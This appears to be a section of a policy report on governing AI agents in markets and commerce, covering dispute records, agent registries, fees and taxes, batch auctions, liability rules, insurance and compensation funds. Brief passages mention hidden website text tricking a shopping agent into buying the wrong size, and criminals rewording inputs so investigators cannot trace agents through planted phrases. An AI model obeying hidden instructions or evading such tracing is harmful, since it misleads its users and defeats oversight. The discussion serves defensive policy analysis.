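| What the records show | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| The permission says size 6 and the shop's offer says size 7 | The agent |
| Both say size 6 | The shop |
| The permission says only "running shoes" | Nobody broke a recorded instruction |
| The permission lacks a valid signature | A fraudster |

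Some disputes would remain. If delivery costs £8, the total is £92, and the records can't show whether Maya meant her limit to include delivery. Hidden text on a website might also trick the agent into choosing size 7. Every signature would still be valid, so finding the trick would require a record of what the agent read. Even when the source of the error is clear, the law or a contract has to determine who repays Maya.

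*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends combining all the evidence in one file, from the permission and price quote to the payment and proof of delivery. As of August 2026, no common standard existed for such a file. If the shop, the agent's provider and the bank each keep records in a different form, investigating an £84 dispute over a pair of shoes may cost more than the shoes are worth.

### Privacy, small operators and false names

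People have objected strongly to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of everyone's trades. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance, and the SEC has approved reducing the customer information the trail holds. Records of agents could reveal more, because an agent may book medical appointments as well as trade shares. Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers could follow an agent's identifier from site to site, as they already do with cookies.

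The uses differ in how much private information they require. Resolving Maya's dispute requires her name and the details of her purchase, but spotting monoculture requires only totals, such as the share of yesterday's trades that came from agents running on each model. Platforms could combine those totals privately, as in Kohli's circuit breaker.

Registration is also a heavier burden for small operators. If keeping an entry accurate costs £2,000 a year, a bank will hardly notice, but a shop whose agent saves it £1,500 will stop using the agent. Regulators could exempt small users, as the SEC does with share traders. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, the SEC's threshold for identifying a large trader is 2 million shares or $20 million in a day. A threshold like that can identify one large firm but miss many small traders selling at once. If 10,000 agents with different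 owners each sell $1 million of shares, they sell $10 billion in total and none reaches the threshold.

An operator can also conceal its identity by stealing or borrowing another agent's identifier, or by registering a hundred companies and giving each a single agent. Signatures make theft harder, and checking who is behind each company makes registering many of them less useful, but these company checks account for much of a registry's cost.

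### Agents that nobody registered

An agent that breaks into a system won't present an identifier, so Chocron and colleagues propose tracing it through the company that supplies its model. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, in a message or web page that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, and the supplier searches its records for the phrase over a short period. A match identifies the customer's account.

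A careful criminal could have another program reword everything before the model reads it. The investigator can then use a distinctive combination of topic, tone and layout, which rewording can't remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task. The method worked well in tests on several kinds of agent, and it doesn't require operators to register anything. But it works only while the agent still reads what the investigator writes, and the supplier has to keep records and search them for strangers.

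It also fails when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no supplier sees the text. If the operator rents the same model from a hosting company, that company can still identify the account from its records. Shops and payment networks can refuse unregistered agents, whichever model the agents use. This protects them against agents that need an account but not against those that break in.

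### Identifying an agent and predicting a crowd

Suppose a registry shows 1,000 trading agents divided equally among ten models. If every agent has to sell after a 5% fall in prices, all 1,000 will sell together, even though the market looks diverse in the registry. Kohli's results imply that a registry meant to warn of fire sales would have to record selling rules as well as models. Operators would resist, because rivals could use the information to sell just before them.

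Many language-model agents have no fixed selling rule to record, so a regulator would have to test how they respond to falling prices and to one another, as in the joint exercises that Danielsson and Uthemann propose. The regulator could use the registry to decide which agents to include. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's unique identifier from attributes that several agents may share. Shared attributes, such as the model or starting instructions, would help the regulator choose a representative sample of the market instead of testing every agent.

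Unique identifiers could also help agents spread out, as numbering the agents did for some models in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments. After an outage, a cloud provider could use registry numbers to assign each agent its own time to reconnect, without knowing who operates it.

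## Charging for the burden placed on others: fees, taxes and capital rules

With a registry, an authority can identify the operators whose agents burden others. It could then charge them for that burden, as Pigou proposed for harmful activities in general. Governments have already tried charging fast traders, share buyers and large banks. The authorities' choice of what to measure largely determined who paid and how easily people avoided the charges.

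### Canada's fee on messages

The Canadian regulator IIROC monitors share trading and recovers the cost from brokers and exchanges. Until April 2012 it divided the bill according to trading volume. It then also charged for messages, meaning every order, change, cancellation and trade. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compares trading in the month before the message fee began with trading in the month after.

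The fee was about 0.022 cents a message. The researchers identified 94 accounts, out of more than 3,500, that sent 82% of all messages. Each averaged 250,000 messages a day, which would cost about $55. Even so, these accounts cut their messages by about 30%. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty strengthened the fee's effect. IIROC was dividing its costs among traders, so nobody knew the price in advance, and anyone who stayed would pay more if others left. IIROC also raised its charge per trade from roughly 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents. That would add $165 a day for one of these accounts if it made 5,000 trades, so the message fee may not explain the whole drop.

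Many of these accounts steadied the market. They supplied the standing offer in about 48% of trades. A trader who makes standing offers has to revise them whenever news arrives. If she is offering $9.99 for a share and bad news cuts its value to $9.95, anyone who reacts before she cancels can sell to her at a 4-cent profit. When revisions cost more, she revises less often and protects herself by offering less from the start. The average cost of trading $10,000 of shares immediately, measured from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, rose from about $6.40 to $7.00.

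Large investors paid this higher cost, but their immediate orders also became more profitable. Small investors paid no more for immediate orders but lost money on their standing offers. For every $10,000 they traded, they were down $3.90 by the end of the day in March and $6.40 in April. These results cover only two months, and something else may have changed, although American message traffic showed no similar drop.

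The fee worked as a way to pay for surveillance. Electronic traders' share of the bill rose from about 80% to over 95%, so the firms that created most of the data paid for most of the monitoring. American exchanges and brokers have not yet agreed on such a split for the Consolidated Audit Trail. But the number of messages an agent sends is a poor measure of the danger it creates. The mutual fund company in the flash crash did its damage by selling 75,000 contracts, and a fee of this size would have cost it less than $20 even if it had sent a separate order for each one.

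### France's tax on share purchases

France has taxed purchases of shares in its largest companies since August 2012. The rate began at 0.2%, later rose to 0.3%, and has been 0.4% since April 2025, according to *Taxe sur les transactions financières*, a study by the French industry association AMAFI. An investor who buys €10,000 of these shares and keeps them overnight now pays €40.

The law exempts market makers, most derivatives and any shares that a trader buys and resells on the same day. ECB (2013) found no lasting effect on volatility or on the gap between buying and selling prices, and gave the exemption for market makers as the likely reason. In Canada, by contrast, exemptions for registered market makers did not cover the high-frequency firms that did the same work informally.

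Early studies found that trading in the taxed shares fell by up to 30%. But some investors had bought in July to avoid the tax, which exaggerated the drop in August. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, allow for this and estimate a lasting fall of only about 3%, though the evidence for any fall is weak. Less actively traded shares were affected most.

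Supporters of financial transaction taxes hope to drive out speculators and leave a calmer market. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, but this did not make the market work better. Lower trading volume made the shares harder to trade. Eichfelder and colleagues found weak evidence that prices became less volatile over longer periods.

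France also introduced a 0.01% tax on high-frequency trading. It applied only to traders headquartered in France who changed or cancelled more than 80% of their orders in a day, and it raised nothing. Italy doubled its similar tax to 0.04% in January 2026 (A&O Shearman's *Italy's 2026 budget law*). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the aim is to discourage algorithmic speculation. Like France, Italy exempts market-making programs (FIRSTonline's *Tobin tax, escluso il 74% delle società quotate*).

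A government that wants both revenue and better behaviour has to compromise, because a tax raises less when people change what they do to avoid it. France expected €1.5 billion a year from its financial transaction tax but collected between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposes a 0.6% rate and includes a forecast that revenue would rise from €2.5 billion to €3.75 billion. This increase is proportional to the increase in the rate, so the forecast assumes that nobody would trade less.

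The French design would do little to prevent a flash crash and could make one worse. A program that buys shares and resells them within seconds pays no tax, while an investor who buys during the crash and holds the shares overnight pays 0.4%, even though buyers of this second kind help most to stop the fall.

### The capital surcharge on large banks

Since 2016, regulators have made the world's most important banks hold extra capital, which is funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The bank keeps this money, but it has to raise more from shareholders and borrow less. If shareholders' money costs a bank 5 percentage points more a year than debt, an extra £6 billion of capital costs it £300 million a year.

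Regulators score each bank in five equally weighted categories: its size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. They use 13 indicators, such as the value of payments the bank handles. For each indicator, they calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks. If a bank's shares in the five categories are 2%, 3%, 5%, 4% and 1%, the average is 3%, which gives a score of 300 points.

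| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The bank in the example needs extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). If its risk-weighted assets total £400 billion, it needs £6 billion of extra capital. If its share in the complexity category doubles to 8%, its score rises to 380 and it needs £8 billion, even though it is no larger. The last step in the table is twice as big as the others, which discourages banks from growing into the top group. That group was empty in the latest list, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

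The capital surcharge reflects how much a bank's failure would hurt other people. If one bank's failure would cost others £10 billion and another's £30 billion, the second has to be a third as likely to fail for the expected harm to be equal. Extra capital makes failure less likely, so the second bank faces a higher surcharge. Under a tax on trading volume, the two banks would pay the same if they traded the same amount.

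Some banks have changed their behaviour in response. In 2015, JPMorgan shed more than $200 billion of deposits, mostly from financial firms, and cut its expected American surcharge from 4.5% to 3.5%. Whether the financial system became safer depends on where those deposits went. Some European banks have also shrunk the activities that raise their scores at the end of December, when regulators measure them, and expanded them again in January. Using averages for the whole year would make this harder.

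The surcharge does not always stop a bank from becoming more important. In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up a group, while the Japanese bank MUFG moved down. FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) attributes that year's moves largely to changes in the banks' activities, especially their complexity. These moves alone can't show what banks would have done without a surcharge.

Banks also lobby over the formula. Six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international rules, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). The Federal Reserve is revising its surcharge formula, which counts short-term borrowing because lenders can withdraw it quickly in a crisis. It proposed to stop measuring this borrowing relative to risk-weighted assets. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change,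 while JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns (Volkova 2026, *Clash of titans*). A formula for AI agents would probably divide operators in the same way.

The bank score measures one firm at a time, so regulators could not apply it to agents unchanged. None of its five categories measures whether firms hold the same assets or would sell at the same moment. If a thousand small operators ran agents that all followed one selling rule, each operator would still score close to zero.

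### Trading races and batch auctions

Traders have too little reason to pay for stability but strong reasons to pay for speed. When the price of S&P 500 futures moves in Chicago, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first trader to accept them makes a nearly certain profit. Firms compete for these profits with microwave links, undersea cables and computers placed next to the exchange's.

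Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) measured the races with nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which revealed who had lost, whereas ordinary trading records show only the winners.

The average large company's shares had 537 races a day, and the winner typically won by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up over a fifth of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races studied, mostly by taking offers from other traders.

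Much of the spending on speed is wasteful, because one firm's faster cable mainly takes profit from another firm. Other investors also pay for the race, because traders who post offers may lose money before they can cancel them and so ask for better prices. This accounts for about 53p of the cost of just over £3 on each £10,000 of trading outside the races, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

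A frequent batch auction could do this without a tax. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and carries them out together at one price. Arriving first within an interval brings no advantage, so a firm that is 5 millionths of a second faster gains only if the news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second, a 1 in 20,000 chance. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.05 while someone is still offering it at $10.00. In continuous trading, the fastest firm buys it and keeps the 5 cents. In a batch auction, the seller has time to cancel. If she doesn't, several firms bid against one another and push the price towards $10.05, so she gets most of the gain.

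Exchanges have little reason to switch to batch auctions on their own, because they sell fast connections and data feeds to traders who compete on speed. Taiwan's exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020. Batch auctions also wouldn't make anyone buy in a crash, although a short wait between auctions may give buyers time to return.

AI agents may start similar races outside finance. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which users want ever faster agents to get them the best deals. A restaurant could spend ten minutes collecting requests for a popular table before choosing among them, so a fast agent would have no advantage over a person with a phone.

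### Paying to crawl

Websites can recover the cost of serving crawlers by charging for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl. The site's owner sets a price per request. If a registered crawler accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site's owner. Otherwise, it returns a message that payment is required.

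Large organisations have found it easier to get paid than small ones. By January 2026, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies paying Wikimedia for high-volume access. Small sites have little bargaining power, and operators who disguise their crawlers as human visitors pay nothing.

Read the Docs' bill of more than $5,000 for 73 terabytes works out at about 7 cents a gigabyte, which suggests roughly what price would cover its costs. But a crawler does little harm to other users at 3 a.m., when the servers are quiet, and much more during a surge like the one after Jimmy Carter's death. Most crawlers can wait, so even a small extra charge at busy times could move their requests to quieter ones. Canada's market makers could not wait, because they had to revise their offers as soon as news arrived.

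Many cloud and AI companies instead limit how many requests a customer can send each minute. A limit makes the load on the provider's servers more predictable than a price does, but it also blocks urgent requests that a customer would pay for. An operator can evade the limit by spreading requests over several accounts, which a registry linking agents to their operators could help detect.

### What an agent's systemic impact would cost

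Tomašev and colleagues suggest making agents pay one another. In one of their examples, two users' agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way and the other compensates it in a separate currency for agents, so the user who gets the room pays the one who doesn't. Someone who wanted the same room but had no agent gets nothing, so the payment covers only part of the burden on others.

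The researchers also suggest that operators could exchange ordinary money for this currency to buy a budget of real-world actions. A regulator could collect a charge on the exchange and set a higher price for riskier actions. Operators would avoid the charge if their agents could do the same things with ordinary money.

A charge for systemic impact is hard to calculate because the harm depends on what everyone else is doing. In the earlier example, agents at 50 firms each sell £20 million of shares after the same fall. Suppose every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, and all the firms get the final price. One firm's sales then lower the price by 0.1%, which costs the other 49 firms £980,000. If that firm sells the same amount when nobody else is selling, it costs other sellers nothing, but it would pay the same tax on volume.

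The right charge would be less than £980,000, because it should cover only the damage from further forced sales, not the money that passes from sellers to buyers. A firm that buys £20 million of shares during the fall reduces that damage, so an accurate scheme would pay the firm. A tax at the French rate would instead charge the firm £80,000 for keeping the shares overnight.

| What to measure | Who could collect | Main weakness |
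|---|---|---|
| Orders and requests | The exchange, payment network or cloud provider | Penalises agents that keep their offers up to date |
| Purchases held overnight | The tax authority | Misses trading within the day and charges buyers in a crash |
| Use of a popular model | The model's provider | Misses agents that share a selling rule but not a model |
| Expected sales after a 5% fall in prices | A regulator, through brokers | Agents may act differently in a real crash |

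A charge on popular models could be worthwhile for some risks. In the earlier market of 1,000 similar agents, one operator's switch to an unrelated model cut the variance of the average trade by about 0.2%. If swings in the average trade cause £500 million of harm a year, and that harm is proportional to the variance, the switch reduces the total harm by about £1 million a year. But in Kohli's simulation, using a variety of models did little to prevent fire sales.

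The last row of the table comes closest to measuring the harm in a fire sale. A regulator could run the test on all the agents together and require more capital from operators whose agents would sell heavily when others were selling. Operators would know the cost in advance, unlike the traders in Canada. They would also keep the money as a reserve, which could let their agents hold shares instead of selling. Small operators might need a simpler rule, such as a lower limit on borrowing for agents that sell automatically.

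#### Choosing a collector

Whoever collects a charge needs a reason to collect it properly. France leaves collection largely to Euroclear, a private company that settles share trades. Another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale says auditors have criticised weak checks and a lack of openness about what Euroclear is paid. It proposes that the tax authority collect the charge itself, using trade records that European rules already require.

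An exchange or cloud provider that kept the revenue might charge too much, or spare its biggest customers to keep them from moving to a rival. A public authority would have less reason to favour large customers, but it would need data from many private companies and might not be able to enforce its rules on operators abroad.

#### Keeping the agents that steady a market

Exempting market makers is the usual way to avoid driving them out of the market, but classing a firm as a market maker doesn't guarantee that it will make serious offers in a crash, as the penny bids of 2010 showed. An exemption for AI agents could depend on whether they kept making offers close to the latest price when the market was falling.

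Exchanges already reward standing offers. In Canada, a trader whose offer for 200 shares led to a trade received a rebate of more than 60 cents, over ten times the regulator's charge for the trade. Such rebates are easiest to earn on calm days, when there are plenty of other buyers. An exchange could pay less on those days and save the money for agents that buy while prices are falling fast. It would then have to stop operators from triggering a fall to collect the reward.

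## Liability, insurance and shared compensation funds

Charges can make operators more careful, but the money usually goes to a government or regulator, not to the people who lose in a crash. Liability law, insurance and compensation funds are meant to repay those people, and they also affect how careful operators are.

### One crash under four liability rules

Suppose a false report that a large bank has failed leads the trading agents of 1,000 operators to sell shares within a minute. A hundred large operators sell £11 million each and 900 small ones sell £1 million each, for a total of £2 billion. Prices recover within the hour, but small investors whose stop-loss orders executed at the bottom have lost £300 million. Every operator had tested its agent and limited how much the agent could sell.

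Negligence law makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Each of these operators can show that it took care, so the investors get nothing from them. Suing the company that developed the agents' model may not help either. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI failure can result from several companies in the supply chain each making reasonable choices, so that none is fully responsible.

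Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, as the law often does with explosives. The investors would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove whose sale caused their loss. Even the largest operators each made only 0.55% of the sales, and if any one of them had not sold, the price would have fallen almost as far. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent does harm using strategies it picked up from thousands of other agents. That harm may be impossible to trace to one person's choices.

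Market-share liability can let people claim compensation when they cannot prove which company's product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman claimed that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which of them had made the pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court let her claim from companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

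Under the same rule, each operator in the crash would owe 15p for every pound of shares its agent sold, which is £1.65 million for a large operator and £150,000 for a small one. If the small operators had only £50,000 each, the investors would get £210 million. American courts have seldom applied the rule to other products, and selling £1 million of shares is normally harmless, so the courts might not extend it to a crash.

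Joint and several liability lets victims recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible, so they can still be compensated when some operators can't pay. If the large operators share the small ones' unpaid £90 million equally, each pays £2.55 million instead of £1.65 million, and the investors get everything back. But a large operator can't inspect the other 999 agents or choose who else trades in the market. It may leave, and then there would be fewer operators able to pay for the next crash.

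| Rule | What the investors receive | What stops them receiving more |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | £0 | Every operator took reasonable care |
| Strict liability | Probably £0 | Nobody can show whose sale caused the loss |
| Market-share liability | £210 million | Small operators run out of money |
| Joint and several liability, if the court also accepts that all the sellers caused the loss | £300 million | Nothing, as long as the large operators can pay |

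Strangers who lose only money face a further obstacle, because English and American courts generally reject negligence claims for lost income when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. The café owner who could not take cards over lunch would probably lose in court even if all fifty shops had been careless. Claims also depend on records of whose agent acted, which a registry could supply, and on losses big enough to be worth suing over. A driver's loss of €22 a year is too small.

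### The law at the end of 2026

New EU rules on defective products cover those that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and its maker is strictly liable if a defect causes injury or damages private property or data. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. If a faulty agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but the investors and the café owner would not, because the rules don't cover purely financial losses and only individuals can claim.

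The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness led to an AI system's harmful output. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes both reforms as a sign that EU institutions recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove a claim. But the directive would not have helped the investors much, because they would still have had to show that an operator was at fault.

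In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that explains how existing law applies to new technology, consulted in January on a draft statement about harm from AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the taskforce left open how a contract between operators to share risk affects what they owe to someone outside the contract when harm involves several agents. The question arises both in negligence law and under the rules that make people liable for those who act on their behalf.

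The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. One reason is that companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks, so victims can't easily find out what went wrong.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model for assigning blame to a group of agents, because a company pays for harm that no single employee fully caused. But a company has a bank account and owners who agreed to invest in it, and the thousand operators in the crash share neither unless someone sets up a fund.

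### Operators that cannot pay

An operator with few assets has little to lose from a claim. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Lawyers call a person who can't pay the full award judgment-proof.

Suppose an operator has a 6% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss, and safeguards costing £15,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguards prevent an average of £30,000 of harm a year, so they are worth buying. But if the operator has only £300,000, that is the most it can lose under strict liability. The safeguards then save it an average of only £9,000 a year (3% of £300,000), so it has no financial reason to buy them.

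Negligence works better here because an operator with safeguards has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Buying them therefore removes its whole expected liability of £18,000 (6% of £300,000). The safeguards are worth buying for operators with assets above £250,000 under negligence, but only for those with assets above £500,000 under strict liability. Negligence therefore makes poorer operators more careful, but it leaves victims unpaid when a careful operator causes harm.

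Insurance could compensate those victims, but operators with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of her premium would pay for losses she would otherwise never bear.

Governments can require insurance, as they do for drivers. In the example, full cover costs £60,000 a year without safeguards and £30,000 with them, before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer can check for safeguards, the £30,000 discount easily justifies buying them. If it can't, the operator pays the same premium with or without them and no longer risks even its own £300,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, therefore finds that compulsory cover can make people more careful or less so. An insurer could easily check that an agent's kill switch works, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone is watching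 the agent.

A government could instead let operators run agents only if they have enough money to pay for the harm their agents might cause. As Shavell notes, this may exclude people whose activities are worthwhile. A shop whose agent earns it £40,000 a year and causes an average of £5,000 of harm a year should probably keep the agent, but it may not have the £1 million required.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes starting with full liability for operators and moving gradually towards compulsory insurance and a cryptocurrency stake that each agent would forfeit if it caused harm. The cryptocurrency may lose much of its value in the same crash that leads to the claims, so a stake in cash or short-term government bonds would be safer.

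### Why insurers fear a shared model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer seldom pays more than £20 million a year. But if all the operators use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer must pay £1 billion that year, about fifty times as much.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single AI fault that led to 10,000 claims. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that excludes claims involving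 almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professional firms.

Other insurers are selling new cover. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites a liability product from HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not help after the crash, because each agent did what its operator had designed it to do.

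*Acting with AI* also suggests that professional liability insurance should cover bad advice from an agent, as it does a careless accountant's advice, while harm from an agent that drifts from its instructions may need a new type of cover. The paper warns that insurance could make operators careless unless their liability depends on whether they made checks, such as verifying the limits on what their agents can do.

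Ordinary American insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents. Victims can still claim compensation, because reactor owners must take part in a separate scheme.

### Four compensation funds

#### Nuclear accidents

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. A $2 billion accident would therefore cost the insurer $500 million and the owners about $15.8 million per reactor.

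Reactor owners may have to pay a further 5%, which would bring the total available under the scheme to about $16.3 billion. After that, Congress must decide whether to provide more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) states that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. This limit protects the owners' finances, but collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

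No accident has been large enough to draw on the shared layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families returned what they had not spent. The total cost, including legal fees, was about $71 million. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which should help victims get compensation sooner.

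After an accident, the owner of the safest reactor contributes as much as the owner of the reactor that had it, which gives owners a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects every plant, though fear of stricter regulation and public anger probably influenced them more than the shared bill did.

#### Oil spills

The company responsible for an oil spill in the United States must pay for the damage, in most cases up to a legal limit. A federal fund can pay for the clean-up and victims' claims immediately, then recover the money from the company. A tax on oil, most recently 9 cents a barrel, provided most of the fund's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired at the end of 2025, but the fund had recently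 been earning more in interest than it spent.

The oil spill law lets people claim lost profits, so a seaside café can claim them after a spill, unlike the café in the payment outage. A similar law for agents could give third parties the same right even without a compensation fund.

The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill. BP and other companies paid about $67 billion directly after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. If a company with few assets had caused it, the fund could have covered only about 2% of that amount, and the victims and taxpayers would have borne most of the rest. The fund therefore works well for moderate spills, or when the company responsible is rich.

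#### Bank deposits in 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, American deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The authorities feared runs on other banks, so they protected all the deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion. The deposit insurance fund paid first, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then recovered the money from surviving banks. The failed banks' shareholders and bondholders got no protection.

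By law, the FDIC can consider who benefited when it divides such a cost. It charged only banks with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits, because their customers were the most likely to withdraw their money in a run. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), 110 banking groups were still paying in September 2025, out of nearly 4,400 insured institutions. Each pays a total of about 0.265% of its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, in eight quarterly instalments. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits pays about $53 million in total.

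The charge is based on deposits from December 2022, before the failures, so no bank could avoid it by changing its business later. Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure made the charge necessary, contributed nothing to it. If the government had insured all deposits from the start, that bank would have paid premiums for years before it failed.

#### The Nasdaq default of 2018

A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers of futures, so that each can collect even if the other fails. Each member posts margin and contributes to a default fund. Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader, had bet on the gap between Nordic and German power prices. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by €5.56. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the clearing house's margin model covered a change of about €4.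 Aas could not meet the call for more margin.

Nasdaq invited only four members to the auction in which it closed his positions. *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an article by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, reports a loss of €114 million. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members' default fund paid the remaining €107 million, or 94% of the loss. Nasdaq had set aside another 200 million kronor, about €19 million, but its rules required the members' money to be used first. Each member had to replace about 68% of its contribution within days.

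Sweden's financial regulator found that Nasdaq had not made sure members had enough money (Finansinspektionen, *Warning and administrative fine*, 2021). Aas was the only individual among the members of its commodity market. The regulator fined Nasdaq 300 million kronor, about €30 million, and a Stockholm court upheld the fine, as PostTrade 360 reported. The fine was more than four times Nasdaq's share of the loss, but it went to the Swedish state, not to the members. The regulator also found an error in Nasdaq's margin calculations but later clarified that it had not established that this error caused the 2018 losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

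Chris Perkins of Citigroup, which is a member of many clearing houses, complained that the defaulter should have paid. Clearing houses reply that they can't afford to bear much more. An executive at Eurex Clearing said that contributing a tenth of its default fund would cost two years of profits. An executive at ICE, a rival clearing house, said ICE would have demanded extra margin for a position as large as Aas's, enough to cover the loss. Extra margin makes the risk-taker pay, but, like the capital surcharge on large banks, it would miss many small agents that all follow the same selling rule.

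| Fund | Who pays first | Who pays next | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | The site's insurer, up to $500 million | All reactor owners, equally per reactor | About $16.3 billion, then Congress decides |
| Oil spills | The company responsible, usually up to a legal limit | The fund | $1.5 billion a spill |
| Bank deposits | The deposit insurance fund | Surviving banks with large uninsured deposits | None fixed beforehand |
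| Nasdaq's commodity market | The defaulter, then Nasdaq | The other members | The fund, Nasdaq's second layer and further calls on members |

### Dividing the bill among operators

In a crash caused by many agents, nobody can pick out one trader like Aas or one leaking tanker, so a fund needs a rule for dividing the loss. Suppose A and B run their agents on the same model, and both agents make the same mistake and sell 10 units each. C's agent stays out of the market. If the loss equals the square of total sales, it is 20², or 400.

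Under an equal levy, each operator pays about 133, including C, which did nothing. The Shapley rule instead charges each operator the average amount it adds to the loss when operators join the crash one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Loss added by A | Loss added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 300 |
| B, then A | 300 | 100 |
| Average | 200 | 200 |

C adds nothing to the loss wherever it comes in the order, so it pays nothing. A and B would each have caused a loss of 100 on their own. Selling together caused the other 200, which the rule splits between them.

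With this loss formula, an operator's charge equals its own sales multiplied by total sales. If C had bought 5 units, total sales would have been 15 and the loss 225. A and B would each owe 150, and C would receive 75 for steadying the market.

The charges under this rule add up to the full loss, but they don't give A a strong enough reason not to sell. Without A, the loss would have been 100 instead of 400, so A's sales added 300, but A pays only 200. Charging A and B 300 each would correct this but would collect 600 for a loss of 400. The fund could keep the extra 200 for later crashes, but it should not refund it to A and B in proportion to what they paid, because each would then again pay only 200.

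A real fund would have to estimate how far prices would have fallen without each operator, and the operators would dispute the estimates. With 1,000 operators there are far too many possible orderings of the operators to check, but a computer can average a random sample of them. An equal levy is much simpler, and it is reasonable if every member runs a similar risk and is paying for protection against its own future accidents, as reactor owners are.

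### What a fund for agents would need

If a crash like the earlier one happens once every 20 years on average, a fund has to collect £15 million a year to cover the £300 million loss. If operators pay in proportion to what their agents would sell, a large operator owes £82,500 a year and a small one £7,500. A small operator that could not pay £150,000 after a crash may well be able to pay £7,500 a year beforehand, so collecting the money early solves much of the judgment-proof problem.

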